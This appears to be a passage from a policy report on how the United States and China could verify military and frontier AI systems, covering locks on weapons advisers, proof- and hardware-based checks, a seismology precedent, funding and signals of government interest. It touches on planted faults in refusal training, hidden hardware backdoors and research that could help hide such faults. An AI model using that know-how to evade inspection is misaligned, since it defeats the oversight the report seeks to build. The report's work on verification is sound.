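People outside government have shown the clearest interest in verification. In July 2026, staff of AI companies issued a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodo Design, which builds verification equipment and so has a commercial interest, argues that the United States and China could pace AI development only if they could check each other. It recommends that they agree on a narrow set of claims to verify and keep weights, training data and test questions secret.

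Company staff understand the systems, and some of their companies also supply classified networks. However, staff cannot commit their employers to inspections, much less a defence ministry. A government might also want to verify the pace of training without giving anyone access to its weapons advisers.

Chinese specialists are interested too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for a Tsinghua University centre, Dong says that well-designed systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing weights or data. Xiao, the centre's deputy director, wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition. The articles suggest that a Chinese expert can advocate verification openly, though neither writer was announcing government policy.

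*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad aims for AI into concrete, checkable claims. Its 12 contributors are American, Chinese and other scholars, including Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the earlier study of nuclear locks. The paper sets out three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Most of the methods described earlier fit somewhere in this scheme, and each would place a different burden on a government.

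| Approach | Likely use with the weapons adviser | What the host would probably have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Reviewers read the lock's code, question staff and witness tests | People with access to secret sites or records |
| Proof-based | Cryptography shows that the tested model produced a sampled output | Heavy computing costs and rules for handling failed checks |
| Infrastructure-based | Devices on chips, cables or power lines record what the machines do | Foreign-designed or jointly built equipment in its data centres |

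The uses and costs in the table are inferences from the methods already discussed. Shih and colleagues write mainly about frontier AI, and checks on a secret weapons adviser would require much more trust.

Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to judge what is possible. The nuclear laboratories' exchange in the 1990s gives grounds for both hope and caution, because it produced a working demonstration site but then collapsed amid allegations of spying. One lesson for AI is to agree from the start which information engineers may share across the border, so that those who follow the rules have some protection if relations worsen. Shih and colleagues also look for ways to make verification research trustworthy to both sides. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

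This is evidence of demand among scholars. Chinese academics who write about security with American colleagues probably have at least their government's tolerance, but Beijing gives up almost nothing by tolerating a paper, and the same is true of Washington.

### Reasons to doubt official demand

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Xi used the occasion to urge coordination on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents this as a difference in how the two countries approach governing AI.

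Trump's remark suggests more resistance to a general AI treaty than to a check on weapons. A two-person lock in a command post would not restrict what a company could sell, and Trump objected to global rules while accepting a bilateral dialogue. But some methods for checking the lock's surroundings would need help from chipmakers and cloud companies. An administration that opposes global rules may also resist giving a foreign government any say over how those companies build their products.

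Chip controls are a more serious obstacle. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the best chip China could buy under licence. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute was still unresolved after the summit. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new controls as a test of the improved relationship.

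The export controls make both governments less interested in verification. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably "many years behind" and calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that expects to stay ahead has less reason to open its own systems to inspection in exchange for inspecting its rival's. China would risk exposing its supply routes if it declared all its chips, because the declaration might show how many had arrived despite the controls.

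The controls also make it less likely that the two sides will find a chip supplier they both trust. Suspicion of hardware is already high. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer allegations of security risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips had backdoors. China would have far tougher questions about a device that let Washington check a Chinese command system.

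It is also hard to identify a Chinese body that could carry out or receive an inspection. The Cyberspace Administration assesses generative AI offered to the public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, tests commercial models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, brings together research institutions but has no known power to inspect a developer. It is unclear which of them, if any, could order tests of a frontier model on the state's behalf, and none has publicly known authority over the military's systems.

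Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that concerns over intent, access and verification will trouble the new talks. These concerns would be easier to manage if officials knew who had the authority to approve an agreement. That authority is unclear on the American side too. The Treasury leads the dialogue and the Commerce Department tests commercial models, but neither can give access to a classified command system without the Department of War.

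None of this proves that the governments would refuse a good offer. They have had little reason to reveal what they would accept, because nobody has proposed a specific, affordable check on a military AI system to them. Still, they have so far accepted only talks and a warning line, neither of which exposes their secrets.

### What two decades of seismology achieved

Governments can work on a way of checking before they agree to use it. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts, which designed an international system for detecting underground nuclear tests from the vibrations they send through the earth. The group worked for 20 years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War, and for most of that time its members' governments were not negotiating a complete test ban.

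Their mandate allowed them to work out what a network of seismic stations would detect, but not to judge whether that was good enough to verify a treaty. This kept a political argument out of the technical work. An AI group with a similar mandate could measure how often inspectors found a missing lock or a planted fault in refusal training, and leave governments to decide what detection rate to accept.

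The group also tested its ideas in stages. A similar sequence for AI could start with nothing secret.

| Seismic test | What countries exchanged | A possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1984, with 37 countries | Mainly measurements that each country had taken from its own recordings | Both sides test the same public model and compare results |
| 1991, with 34 countries | Full recordings as well, through centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | Each side sends secret test orders to a mock weapons adviser in sealed hardware |
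| From 1995 | A continuous flow of data, through one centre near Washington | Both sides monitor a mock command post through months of software updates |

When governments negotiated a complete ban on nuclear testing between 1994 and 1996, they already had a design for much of the monitoring system and people from many countries who knew how to run it. The network has since detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. But the treaty has never entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. The group's technical success made an agreement easier to write but could not make governments ratify it.

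Joint research can continue even when a government is reluctant to negotiate. In 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume talks on a complete test ban, but American scientists continued to take part in the group. A government could likewise pay for AI verification research instead of reaching an agreement, and say the tools were not quite ready for as long as that suited it.

Seismologists also had advantages that AI researchers lack. Earthquakes let them practice every day, and the waves from an explosion crossed borders without the host's permission. An AI weapons adviser gives off no such signal. The bigger problem is time, since the models in use would change many times in 20 years. Those changes matter less for a lock than for refusal training.

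An article on the security site War on the Rocks draws a lesson for designing limits on AI from the failed test-ban talks of 1963. It suggests starting with computing power, which is fairly visible, and then moving to hardware that can attest to its own use. The same order would suit joint trials, in which engineers could learn to work together on power meters in an ordinary data centre before anyone asked a military to lend them a command computer.

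### Who would fund the research

Private investors have limited reason to build equipment for a treaty that does not exist. Companies may pay for tools that prove to customers which model processed their data, but few customers need protection against a hostile state that runs the machines itself. If governments want that protection within the five years the Oxford study considers realistic, they will probably have to fund much of the work.

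At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries called for global funds for AI safety and verification research, with money from governments, philanthropists and companies. They also wanted the research to be independent, so that no single country would control the methods the others relied on.

A programme of this kind could work in the open and pay outsiders to attack its designs, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. The attackers should include people who know how intelligence services work, because university researchers may not think of the tricks a defence ministry fears. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Work on open models and mock weapons systems would meet that condition.

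Openness requires some caution, because a state can also use research on detecting hidden faults to hide them better, and a published attack on a lock may work on a real system that nobody has repaired. The programme would need a way to warn both governments before publication. The incident channel might serve this purpose if it were staffed.

The checks would probably cost little compared with military spending on AI. Skilled engineers' time and permission to share advanced equipment would be harder to get. American export controls, for example, could prevent a joint laboratory from giving Chinese researchers access to the chips whose security they were supposed to examine. A licence would be a modest concession, but it would give up something Washington has so far tried hard to protect.

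### Decisions that would show demand

Stronger evidence would come from decisions that require a government to give something up and that a rival could see. Another joint statement in favour of human control would add little.

| Decision | What the government would give up | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a threshold for reporting AI incidents and name a staffed office | Some freedom to stay silent | That it takes notification seriously |
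| Name an evaluator with legal power to test frontier models, including military ones | Control by the ministries that now guard those systems | That foreign inspectors would have someone to work with |
| Fund a joint programme and license the equipment it needs | Money and a small part of its technical advantage | That it wants usable tools |
| Let military engineers join a trial on a mock weapons adviser | Some knowledge of how they think about faults | That defence officials, as well as diplomats, are interested |
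| Build new command systems with the lock on a separate computer that outsiders could examine | Money, and some freedom in design | That it expects to admit inspectors |
| Let a rival test one real lock with dummy orders | Part of a military secret | That it will pay the price of verification |

How a government designs its new command systems may be the best evidence, short of an inspection, of whether it will pay for checks. A defence ministry that put the lock in a separate box, away from targeting data and communications, would be spending money years before any inspector arrived. But it might do this for its own safety, so a rival would look for features that only an outsider needs, such as a port for an inspector's test equipment or a second copy of the lock for the rival to take apart.

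One-sided offers would also be informative. China could invite American scientists to attack a mock adviser built with Chinese chips, or the United States could publish the design of a two-person lock and ask Chinese engineers to find faults. An acceptance would give both governments their first shared test results, though a refusal would not prove that the other side rejected verification in principle.

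Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on a single text of the Shenzhen understanding that defines "human involvement". They could also tell their defence ministries to design a joint test of it on a system that contains no secrets.
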